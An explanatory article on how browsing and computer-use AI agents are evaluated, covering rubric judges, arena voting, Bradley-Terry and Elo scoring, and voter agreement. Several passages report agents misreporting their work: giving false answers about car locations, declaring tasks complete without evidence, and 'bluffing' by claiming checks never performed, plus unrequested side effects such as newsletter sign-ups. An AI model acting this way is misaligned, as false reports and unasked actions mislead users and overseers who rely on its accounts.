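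Huang and colleagues measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judge's agreement with two annotators averaged 0.709 on whether a page supports a claim, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.810. On the rubrics, the figures were 0.628 and 0.642. The judge agrees with people nearly as much as they agree with each other, but people often disagree about how good a piece of work is. The samples were small, with 90 claims and 72 scored parts.

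### What the pass rates mean

The highest strict pass rate was 54.55%, or 42 of the 77 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for it, both running in Anthropic's command-line agent Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's Codex, each passed four tasks fewer. The pass mark has a large effect on these figures:

| Agent and model | Pass mark 75% | Pass mark 85% | Pass mark 95% |
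|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 54.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 81.8% | 54.5% | 15.6% |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.2% | 49.4% | 13.0% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 74.0% | 49.4% | 10.4% |
| All 19 main configurations | 53.9% | 31.7% | 7.4% |

A 54.55% pass rate therefore doesn't mean the work on the other tasks was useless. In the four high-scoring configurations that Huang and colleagues examined, 72% of the parts that lost points still received a 4. Changing the pass mark affects the ranking much less than it affects the pass rates, and a Claude model ranks first at every mark they tried.

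In research tasks, the best models most often lost points by claiming more than the cited page supports. When a bookshop asked for proven ways to grow its newsletter, Opus 5.5 suggested a referral scheme with rewards up to store credit, but the cited page mentioned only a public thank-you. Agents also missed needs that the user hadn't spelled out. One user wanted a quick market check before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term letting, and GPT-6 Sol didn't check whether local rules allow such letting. Grading its response against a reference answer about market prices would not have caught that omission.

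Huang and colleagues also conclude that the harness matters greatly. With GPT-6 Sol, Codex passed 38.96% of tasks and the harness Qwen Code passed 32.47%. But Codex ran at high reasoning effort and Qwen Code at medium, which is the kind of confound that Zhu and colleagues warn about. At medium effort, Codex passed 28.57%, only three tasks fewer than Qwen Code.

Most of these agents worked from a command line rather than a browser. Huang and colleagues tested Codex on 25 of the tasks with web search alone and with control of a real browser, and it passed 32% in both setups. EverydayBench measures the quality of finished work based on live information, and is a weaker test of whether an agent can use a pop-up calendar.

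### False reports and unseen side effects

All these judges can only assess what they receive. WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, which Xue and colleagues left out because some agents don't return one and because the answers often contained false statements. In one run, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, on CarMax. It reported cars in Wisconsin and California as if they were nearby. The screenshots showed that the cars were in the wrong places, so a judge could fail that run without the answer.

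A failure is harder to catch when the agent navigates correctly but reports something false. *Mind2Web 2* describes a similar problem with Operator, which often opened the right page but gave the wrong URL in its answer, in one case differing from the real one by a few words. WebJudge would have no reason to fail such a run. A judge that reads the answer also has to check each statement against the page it came from, as *Mind2Web 2* and EverydayBench do. Even then, the checker has to see the same version of the page as the agent, and a fare may have changed in the meantime.

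Side effects are a more serious gap. Suppose the agent finds the cheapest bus but also signs the user up for a newsletter. The click is in WebJudge's list of actions, but the screenshot that confirms it may score low on relevance to the task and drop out in the second step. The final step checks whether the agent met the key points, and "don't sign up for anything" isn't one of them. Some effects never appear on the screen, such as a seat held for ten minutes or an email to a member of staff, and the tester can't look for them in a live site's database.

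Judging only the finished work hides even more of what the agent did. EverydayBench's rubrics apply only to what the agent delivers, so in the rental task, an agent that sent an enquiry to every landlord could receive the same score as one that only read the listings.

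## How do head-to-head arenas rank browsing agents?

A head-to-head arena lets the user who votes on each battle decide what counts as success, instead of fixing it beforehand as reference answers, key nodes and rubrics do. A statistical model then turns the votes into one score per agent.

### Tasks with no written standard

Anupam and colleagues built BrowserArena because written standards restrict which tasks a test can include. Benchmark tasks are usually much more precise than ordinary requests, and each new one takes engineering work. Since a program often checks the results, people who can't write code can't contribute tasks. One BrowserArena user asked for a comparison of flight prices from Washington to Paris and from Washington to Kyoto but gave no dates. A benchmark author would have to add dates, and probably a cabin class, before anyone could write a correct answer.

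In an arena, the person who made the request also judges the result. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider this essential because only the user knows the intent behind a vague prompt. They treat a vote as a sign of the user's preference, not as proof that the answer was correct.

Voters can also credit partial progress when both agents fail. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 100 selected battles and found that users sometimes preferred an agent that hadn't finished the task if it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to correct its mistakes.

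### One battle on BrowserArena

BrowserArena runs on the open-source code of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. One of its users wanted the last available train that day from Cardiff Central to Barry Docks, according to the ticket site Trainline. A battle over this task goes as follows:

1. The user types the request into a text box.
2. The platform draws two of its five models at random, with equal probability.
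3. The harness, Browser Use, opens a separate Chromium browser for each model.
4. At every step, each model receives the task, its previous steps, the current address, the open tabs and a numbered list of page elements. Models that can process images also get a screenshot with the same numbers drawn on it.
5. The model replies with a judgment on whether its last goal succeeded, a note of what it has done so far, its next goal, and one or more actions.
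6. When both runs have ended, the user sees the two answers and an animation of each run, and votes for left, right or a tie.

Separate browsers keep the agents from interfering with each other's tabs and cookies, but the agents still share the live site. If the task were to buy the last seat on a train, at most one agent could succeed.

Anupam and colleagues recruited participants from the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The researchers asked for tasks that involve clicking through websites, such as comparing bus fares from Boston to New York next Saturday. They did not allow questions that a chatbot or a page of search results could answer, such as the names of the Beatles. Besides voting, participants marked individual steps as correct or incorrect. A typical response took about 35 minutes.

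The study collected 213 responses, but outages, logging problems and invalid entries left 109 usable battles from 98 people. It compared five models from early 2025: DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1 came first, although it was the only one that couldn't process screenshots. The leaderboard is now dated, but its method is still a good example of how an arena produces a ranking.

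### From votes to scores

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each model i a strength bᵢ and setting the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ)).

Two agents of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. If A wins 7 of 10 battles against B, and B wins 6 of 10 against C, the best-fitting strengths put A ahead of B by ln(7/3) = 0.85 and B ahead of C by ln(6/4) = 0.41. A is then 1.25 ahead of C, so the formula predicts that A would win 78% of battles against C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

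With more models, the results rarely fit together so neatly. A computer then looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. It adds up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities,

log L(b) = Σ log P(winner beats loser), summed over all battles,

and adjusts the strengths until the sum can't rise any further. At that point, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals the number it actually won.

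Arenas usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess. Wang and colleagues use

Eᵢ = 400 · log₁₀(exp(bᵢ)) + 1000.

The 1000 is arbitrary, because only differences between scores affect the predictions. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

Arenas need a rule for scoring ties. Wang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, and because about a third of their votes were ties, this pulls the scores closer together. A model that wins 60% of its decisive votes and ties a third of its battles scores about 57%. Elo gaps from arenas with different tie rules are therefore not directly comparable. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of four ranking methods in which the method and its implementation could each change the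 results from the same votes.

Anupam and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw 109 battles at random from the 109 real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fit the strengths again. They do this 100 times and take the middle 95% of each model's scores as its confidence interval. With 100 rounds, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 rounds. LMArena (now called Arena), the company behind Chatbot Arena, has replaced the bootstrap with a much faster formula that gives the interval directly.

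Since November 2025, Arena has also published a "rank spread" for each model, a range from a best to a worst rank. The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's. If all five models' intervals overlap, each has a spread from 1 to 5, and the order in the table could be due to chance.

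The Bradley-Terry model also assigns each agent a single strength, so the score of an agent that is excellent at shopping and poor at research depends on how many users asked for each. To see whether rankings varied with the type of task, Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of their users' tasks by how closely they resembled OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in both groups, but UI-TARS-1.5, which does well on OSWorld, ranked higher on the OSWorld-like tasks than on the others.

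### What 109 battles can show

Each battle involves two models, so 109 battles among five models give each one about 44. For a model that wins about half of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 44) ≈ 0.15.

So the model's true win rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. A 65% win rate would put it about 100 Elo points above its average opponent. The gap between two models is even less certain, at about 130 points either way, because both scores are estimates.

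It can take hundreds of direct battles to tell which of two models is better. If one model truly wins 55% of the time, and its observed win rate is also exactly 55%, the margin of error excludes 50% only after about 380 battles. Even then, the observed rate would fall below 55% about half the time by chance, and the test would miss the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 780 battles.

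An arena with several models can also compare two of them indirectly, using their battles with the others. If all the models are of similar strength and every pair meets equally often, the total number of battles needed is about the number of models minus one, times the number needed when only two models compete. Five models therefore need about four times as many battles as two.

| True win rate | Elo gap | Battles for one pair alone | Battles in a five-model arena |
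|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 57% | 50 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 | 780 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 190 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 | 115 |

BrowserArena's 109 battles could reliably separate two models only if one beat the other about three times out of four. This assumes no ties, a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The battles are weak evidence that R1 was the best of the five models, because it would have come first one time in five even if all five had been equally good.

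The payments that Anupam and colleagues report add up to about $1,000 for the 213 responses, or roughly $9 per usable battle. At that rate, collecting the 3,100 battles needed to detect a 55% win rate would cost about $28,000, before Prolific's fees and the cost of running the models. A simpler survey that asked only for a vote would probably cost less.

### What each arena holds fixed

Other arenas differ from BrowserArena in what they keep the same between agents and in the signal they use for ranking. Miroyan and colleagues compare written answers based on web searches. Wang and colleagues give both agents an identical computer. In Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, each user works with only one model, and there are no battles.

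| Platform | Kept the same | Signal | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserArena | Task and harness | Votes | Models in one harness |
| Search Arena | Question | Votes | Models with their search settings |
| Computer Agent Arena | Task, computer and step limit | Votes | Complete agents in a mix of harnesses |
| Agent Arena | Harness, but not the task | User feedback and command errors | Models in Arena's harness |

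### Search Arena: comparing written answers

Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a separate tab on Chatbot Arena. Two anonymous models search the web and answer the same question, and the user votes for the better answer. In seven weeks, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. By the rule above, these votes are equivalent to about 1,050 direct battles for each pair, enough to detect a 55% win rate.

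Each of the 13 entries is a model with particular search settings. Sonar Pro appeared twice, winning an average of 63.9% of its battles when given a large amount of search material and 57.6% when given a medium amount. A ranking of models alone would have hidden that difference.

Miroyan and colleagues also extended the Bradley-Terry model to estimate what else influences votes. They added the difference between the two answers in some feature x, such as length, to the difference in strength:

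P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ + γx))).

The coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes when the models' strengths are held constant. For length it was 0.334, so one unit of the standardised difference in length multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.4, equivalent to 58 Elo points. The number of citations also had a positive coefficient, 0.209. In a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, citations irrelevant to the claim were associated with votes almost as strongly as citations that supported it (0.27 and 0.29). These are correlations, and longer answers may be better in ways that the statistical model doesn't measure.

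The same method can correct for known biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company found in 2026 that users favoured the answer on the left in battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. It added a term to the fit so that this bias no longer affects the models' scores. Search Arena is still in use and added eight recent models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

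The main limitation of ranking web agents by having users compare two pieces of text is that a model can rank first without being able to operate a calendar or put an item in a basket.

### Computer Agent Arena: identical computers, different harnesses

Wang and colleagues match the conditions of a battle more closely than BrowserArena does. The user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, and the platform starts two virtual machines with the same software, files and settings. The user can also open a website or upload a file on both machines. Two anonymous agents then work on the task at the same time, each using screenshots of its own desktop and taking at most 50 steps. Running them in parallel limits the effect of changes to live websites, though a site can still treat the two agents differently.

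Some of the tasks take place outside the web. Users chose a Chrome browser as the starting set-up 45.5% of the time, and other set-ups involved office documents or code. Wang and colleagues removed tasks that needed an online account or a payment, so the ranking leaves out many of the state-changing actions that users might want from an agent.

They collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after filtering out invalid submissions and dropping the weakest models. Users also marked whether each agent had completed the task correctly. The twelve agents have all been overtaken since. These are six of them:

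| Agent | Elo | Rank | Judged correct | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 1 | 52.0% | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 2 | 52.3% | 507 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 3 | 49.9% | 533 |
| Operator | 1064 | 4 | 37.4% | 511 |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 8 | 34.3% | 108 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 12 | 11.8% | 377 |

The ranking differs from Online-Mind2Web's, where human reviewers put Operator 5 percentage points ahead of Claude 3.7. Here Claude leads by 76 Elo points, equivalent to an expected win rate of 61% against Operator. Wang and colleagues attribute such reversals to their wider range of tasks and to users judging how an agent works as well as what it achieves. Both probably matter. Operator's correctness is 12.5 percentage points below that of UI-TARS, yet its Elo score is only 28 points lower. This may be because agents on this platform can ask users for clarification, which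 Wang and colleagues say Operator does well. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many.

Small gaps in the table are less reliable than Wang and colleagues suggest. The top two scores differ by only 27 points, and with 400 to 500 votes per agent, the usual margin is about 30 points either way. Their confidence intervals would normally overlap, though Wang and colleagues report that they don't. Their estimate of a 90% chance of detecting a 50-point gap also looks too high. By the rule above, even an 80% chance requires about 400 direct battles per pair, or about 260 if ties count as half a win, and 2,201 votes among twelve agents are equivalent to only about 200. Claude 3.7's lead over Operator, however, is large enough to be credible.

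The agents ran on identical computers but in different software, so the ranking doesn't compare models alone. Operator and Claude 3.7 ran in their makers' own software, while models without an official agent ran in a standard harness that Wang and colleagues wrote. CoAct-1 was a complete system built on OpenAI's o3 that could also write code. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the boundary of what is being compared changes from row to row. Wang and colleagues interpret the low rankings of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a sign that general models don't automatically make good computer-use agents, but a harness that suited those models poorly could also explain the rankings.

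The step limit can also affect the ranking. Wang and colleagues cut 100 pairs of runs to their first 15 steps and collected new votes. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the original ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. Short battles put agents that prepare carefully and finish late at a disadvantage.

### Agent Arena: ranking without battles

Head-to-head comparison is difficult when a task takes an hour and the user has to give instructions along the way. Following two agents doubles the work, and the user's corrections soon make the two runs different. Agent Arena instead assigns each session to one randomly chosen model. The user works with it as they would with any assistant, and Arena derives the scores from what happens in the session.

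In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. The largest categories were writing code (17.5%) and research and lookup (10.8%). Agents searched the web in 27.1% of sessions. Arena also lists tools for fetching pages, writing files and running commands in a sandbox, but it doesn't list a browser in which the agent can click and fill in forms. Agent Arena therefore covers only part of what a web agent does, mainly finding and using information.

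Arena currently ranks models on four signals:

- **Task completion:** whether the user confirms that the task is done.
- **Praise vs complaint:** whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** how well the model follows what the user wants, including after corrections.
- **Bash reliability:** how rarely the model causes errors in the commands it runs.

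For each signal, Arena estimates the effect of using a model m as

effect(m) = average outcome with m − average outcome across all models.

If users confirmed success in 60% of tasks with one model and the average over all models was 52%, that model's effect would be +8 percentage points. The comparison is fair on average because models are assigned at random, so no model systematically receives easier tasks or more patient users. However, two models never attempt the same request, so differences between tasks add noise that only a large number of sessions can average out. The method, which Arena calls causal tracing, gives more weight to recent sessions and averages the signals into one overall score.

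The large number of sessions makes up for much of the noise. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), one of several rankings drawn from these sessions, listed 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions on 22 November, an average of about 15,400 sessions per model. If every session had a yes-or-no outcome, the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be less than one percentage point. The real margins are wider, since models differ in how many sessions they have and not every user gives feedback.

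Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These points come from single sessions, so the gap doesn't imply the 65% chance of winning a battle that it would in an Elo ranking. In August, Arena (2026) was still reporting its overall scores as percentages relative to the average model, with Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86%. Each strong new model raises that average, so an existing model's score can fall even if its behaviour doesn't change.

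The ranking also depends on how Arena defines the signals. Steerability at first measured only how well a model responded to a correction, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. The original bash signal counted how many attempts a model needed to recover from an error and ignored sessions without errors. Arena redefined both in the autumn of 2026, and many models' scores shifted after the bash change. Votes avoid this problem because each user decides what matters, but different users may then be judging different things.

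Arena assigns models at random, but when a response is likely to fail and leave a session unusable, its system may switch to another model so that the user can continue. The rest of the session then reflects the second model's work, starting from the point where the first was doing badly.

For now, Agent Arena ranks only the main model, which decides which tools to use. Arena plans to randomise other parts of the agent, such as the tools and the instructions in the harness, and to estimate the effect of each. In a separate study of coding agents in September 2026, Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar. A comparable study of browsing agents would show how much the harness affects an agent's place in these rankings.

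## How far can the votes be trusted, and what do they miss?

The Bradley-Terry model gives every vote the same weight, whether the voter studied both runs or guessed. To check the votes, researchers can show the same pairs of runs to other people and see whether they pick the same winners.

### Voting again on the same runs

Anupam and colleagues randomly selected 25 BrowserArena battles and recruited new people through Prolific to judge them. These annotators saw each run's text record and animation, then chose agent 1, agent 2 or a tie. They made 165 judgments, six or seven per battle, and spent an average of 57 seconds on each.

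| Who agreed with whom | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of new annotators with the original voter | 63.2% | 100% |
| New annotators with each other | 57.6% | 83% |

People seldom disagreed about which agent was better, but they disagreed more often about whether the difference was large enough to matter. If both agents find the last train to Barry Docks but only one gives the platform, one voter may prefer that agent while another calls the battle a tie. Anupam and colleagues interpret the rise in the same way.

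Part of the rise in agreement comes from having two options instead of three, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time rather than a third. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If voters used all the options equally often, kappa would rise from about 0.36 to 0.66, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

Dropping ties also hides how thin some majorities are. If three of seven annotators choose agent 1 and four choose a tie, the majority is for a tie, but without the ties agent 1 wins unanimously on three votes. BrowserArena's leaderboard accepts ties, so the lower figures describe its votes better.

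The sample is very small. A rate of 63.2% matches 12 out of 19 but no whole number out of 25, so some battles were probably left out of the comparison. With 19 battles, the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way. The annotators were also judging other people's requests, so they could tell whether an agent had found a flight but not whether the original user would have accepted a night at the airport to save $40.

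Random disagreement between voters mostly makes differences between models harder to detect. If each voter picks the better run with probability a, and voters make mistakes independently, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 83% then implies that a is about 0.91. A model whose runs are really better 75% of the time would win only about 70% of the votes, and detecting its advantage in a five-model arena would take about 190 battles instead of 115. A bias that voters share is a bigger problem, because collecting more votes doesn't remove it.

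Computer Agent Arena has somewhat better evidence on agreement. Wang and colleagues had three people label each of 100 runs and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.78 for whether the agent had done the task correctly, 0.72 for preference, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety. Written criteria may improve agreement. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of agent runs using a rubric for each type of task and reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86. But the set excluded pairs on which a model judge had given inconsistent verdicts, so the remaining pairs were probably easier to judge.

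### Can a model vote instead?

A model judge would cost much less than the roughly $9 that BrowserArena paid per usable battle. Anupam and colleagues gave the 25 battles to GPT-4o and o4-mini, both now long out of date, and took the majority of five answers from each. GPT-4o matched the original voter in 68% of battles and o4-mini in 58%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it saw only the text record and fell to 48% when it saw only the animation, although it reported more confidence with the animation alone.

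The figures from Anupam and colleagues don't really support their conclusion that there is a sizable gap between models and people. With ties included, GPT-4o agreed with the original voters slightly more often than the majority of new annotators did. People's agreement was much higher with ties excluded, but there is no matching figure for the models.

The 79% figure also calls for caution. If this comparison also covered 19 battles, GPT-4o's improvement from 68% to 79% came from just two of them. The text record also includes the agent's own account of whether each step succeeded. If that account is false and both the judge and the voter believe it, they will agree but both be wrong.

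Newer judges have been tested mainly on other kinds of agent work. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had users compare pairs of complete data analyses, then gave 500 of the pairs to three current models to judge. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did the same with 6,858 pairs of web applications. *BlenderWorld* (2026) used 147 pairs of 3D scenes on which at least two of three reviewers agreed.

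| Study | What the judge compared | Ties | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anupam and colleagues | Browsing runs | Kept | 58–68% |
| Sun and colleagues | Data analyses | Not offered | 66–67% |
| Chi and colleagues | Web applications | Removed | 66–69% |
| *BlenderWorld* | 3D scenes | Kept | 77–83% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Without ties, random guessing scores 50%, so 67% is only a modest result. But Sun and colleagues compare their judges with one person's vote per pair, and even a perfect judge would disagree with some of those votes. *BlenderWorld*'s majority labels contain less noise, which may be one reason for its higher figures. Its judges also did worse when the two scenes had similar scores, and these close contests decide a ranking.

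In the experiment most relevant to web agents, Chi and colleagues had a computer-use agent try out each application and gave the judge a recording. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the human vote 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with the recording. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no statistically clear gain. So images no longer seem to hurt, as they did with GPT-4o, but they help less than one might expect.

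Some of the disagreement between users and model judges is systematic. When one of two analyses had more figures, users in Sun and colleagues' study chose it 69.7% of the time and the model judges 56.7%. The judges were more likely to choose the analysis that had used more tools. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs, and the judges did so in 25 to 29. This comparison may favor the judges, since they also decided which report was more correct.

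These differences change the ranking. Over the same 500 pairs, the rank correlation between the human leaderboard and each judge's leaderboard was only 0.46 to 0.64. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, found a similar correlation of 0.47 between ordinary model judges and experts who compared literature reviews. A judge calibrated on the experts' votes reached 0.79. The study had about 3,000 expert judgments, far more than BrowserArena's 109 votes.

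Models can also favour their own work. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. On BrowserArena, o4-mini was both a contestant and a judge.

### Marking single steps

A vote doesn't show why an agent lost, but the marks that BrowserArena's users gave to individual steps can help. Users judged the actions in each step against the goal the model had set for that step, and explained what was wrong. A sensible action in pursuit of a pointless goal therefore still counts as correct.

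Anupam and colleagues then looked for mistakes that recurred across the 218 runs. For each run, GPT-4o proposed four short descriptions that fitted the user's comments on that run but not the comments on five other runs. A program grouped the 872 descriptions and kept the groups that best summarised the comments. A second tool, Docent, found similar groups.

From these groups they chose three problems to study further: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and agents that go straight to a web address instead of searching first. In the groupings that list them, CAPTCHAs and other human checks account for only 15 runs (7%) and trouble with cookie notices for only 12 (6%), while repeated parsing errors affected about a quarter of the runs. As with Han's contest agent, such errors may come from the harness as much as from the model.

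Models are not yet a good replacement for people here either. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four model judges tried to find the step where an agent's run went wrong. All four chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, although in 56 runs at least two chose steps no more than one apart. Judges from the same model family also tended to make the same errors, so agreement between two of them is only weak evidence that they are right.

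### Three follow-up studies

For each of the three problems, Anupam and colleagues wrote a larger set of tasks meant to trigger it and ran all five models on them. They labelled the trivia runs by hand and the runs from the other two sets with o4-mini.

The first set had 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably showed the agents a CAPTCHA. All the tasks were requests for information, such as the cheapest hotel in Houston on given dates. When blocked, the models differed in how many approaches they tried and how readily they turned to another site. Anupam and colleagues take o4-mini's wider range of approaches as a sign that it handles CAPTCHAs better. But they counted attempts, not completed tasks, and the owner of a site that shows a CAPTCHA may not want automated visitors at all. A voter who sees only that one agent got the hotel price and the other didn't will probably vote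 for the one that kept trying.

The second set had 80 tasks on the BBC's website, such as listing the day's top ten headlines, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Model | Detected the banner | Closed it | Declared the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
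| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

Even the models that detected the banner rarely managed to close it. These models are from early 2025, but the near-perfect Online-Mind2Web scores of 2026 suggest that current agents get past most banners.

The problem barely appeared in the third set, which had 100 trivia questions. The models almost always searched Google, and only one of the 500 runs went directly to Wikipedia. In nine other runs, o4-mini answered without looking anything up. Gemini failed on 50 questions. Trivia questions don't name a website, so they were probably a poor way to reproduce a mistake that users had seen in tasks such as finding a train on Trainline.

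### Why did a text-only model come first?

R1, BrowserArena's text-only winner, never detected the BBC's banner, yet it marked more than twice as many tasks complete as any other model. If those tasks were not complete, voters may have ranked the least reliable agent first.

Anupam and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that R1 consistently misleads users about closing banners. The judge found no run in which R1 noticed a banner, so R1 probably seldom claimed to have closed one. "Complete" in the table means only that the agent said it had succeeded, and the study reports no check of the agent's answers against the BBC's pages.

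R1 may even have been right much of the time. A banner covers the headlines on the screen but usually leaves them in the page's code, and Browser Use can extract a page's content as text. An agent that never saw the banner could have listed the headlines correctly, while the others used their steps trying to close it. Claude detected the banner every time and declared only two tasks complete.

Voters may also reward confidence. An agent that presents a tidy answer looks better than one that admits it got stuck, and voters have to check the answer against the pages in the animation. This problem has persisted since R1. Arena (2026) calls presenting incomplete work as complete "bluffing", and describes it as rarer than openly leaving something out but more consequential. Its October 2026 comparison of 27 models in 90,000 sessions found that even the best models sometimes claim to have made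 checks they never performed.

Another possible explanation is that R1 did well by chance, since it had so few battles. Banners also caused trouble in only a small share of the arena's runs, so a weakness that makes R1 fail a BBC task might lose it very few votes. Checking R1's 43 claims of success against the pages it visited would show whether they were true. To find out whether false claims win votes, researchers could show new annotators the same battles with any false claims pointed out and see how many votes change.

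### Who votes, and what sways them

Most criticism of vote rankings concerns Chatbot Arena, where people compare written answers, and not all of it applies to browsing agents.

Public arenas rely on whoever chooses to take part. On Computer Agent Arena, 237 members of the public cast 1,773 of the 3,418 original votes, more than seven each, while 821 paid participants cast about two each. The public group therefore had about as much influence as a paid group more than three times its size. BrowserArena avoided this by paying everyone, but people paid to invent tasks may not ask for what they would really want from an agent. Its voters also all came from five mainly English-speaking countries.

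Careless voting is easier to deal with. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ran for four days at a language-model conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. A browsing arena could require enough time to watch both animations, though this can take much longer than reading an answer.

Presentation also affects votes on browsing agents, since their runs usually end in a written answer. Search Arena's voters favoured longer answers and more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. Sun and colleagues found that figures and tables made an analysis more likely to win, independently of which models were competing, but extra words did not.

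Arena has responded to this kind of criticism with a score that combines votes with the correctness of a model's claims, described in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). Users can switch it on for the text and search rankings. When Arena introduced it in July 2026, most OpenAI models rose, while Anthropic's fell or stayed where they were. The score corrects for false statements about the world, but catching a false report of what the agent did, such as "I checked all three sites", requires looking at the run.

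### Choosing the best of many entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Around the same time, people questioned Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard. The arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that this entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, added the public version of Llama 4 to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

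LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every company may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. It says it helped Cohere, where the paper's corresponding authors work, to test nine. It also disputes the paper's suggested boost of more than 100 points, saying the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. Its own estimate is about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

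LMArena's estimate is plausible for an arena of its size. If a company tests 50 equally good versions, the best score will on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high. With 3,000 votes, a standard error is roughly 6 Elo points, so the best score would be about 14 points too high. The error is larger with fewer votes. BrowserArena had about 44 battles per model, so its standard error is about 52 points, and the best of only ten equally good versions would on average score about 80 points too high.

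This didn't happen on BrowserArena, because Anupam and colleagues chose the five models themselves and ran them through a public service. It would be a serious risk if a small browsing arena accepted private entries from developers. Customising an agent to win votes would be a risk in an arena of any size, since more votes would only confirm that people like the agent.

### When both agents fail

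Many arenas let voters choose "both are bad". BrowserArena, which rewards partial progress, doesn't count such votes, so its ranking can't show whether the winner was any good.

Votes that both responses are bad can be common even for chatbots. They made up 129 of the 1,291 valid votes in *RSI Arena*, compared with 159 ties. Browsing agents probably fail together more often than chatbots do, because one CAPTCHA can stop both. Recording these votes as ties would count two agents that got stuck on the home page the same as two that found the requested train.

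Zhao and colleagues record "tie" and "both bad" as separate outcomes so that later users of their data can treat them differently. Wang and colleagues ask voters which agent they prefer and, separately, whether each agent completed the task. This design is better for browsing agents because it credits partial progress and still shows when the preferred agent failed. Evaluators could also add a question about safety, though voters could answer it only from what the recording shows.

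## How much do results change because websites change?

Votes and judges' verdicts both describe a run on the day it took place. If an agent scores 62% on a live benchmark in May and 57% in June, changes to the websites may explain the drop, but it could have other causes, and the two scores alone don't show which.

### Five sources of variation

The model itself also varies between runs. It normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so two runs of the same task can diverge from the first click. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. On its expense-claim task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

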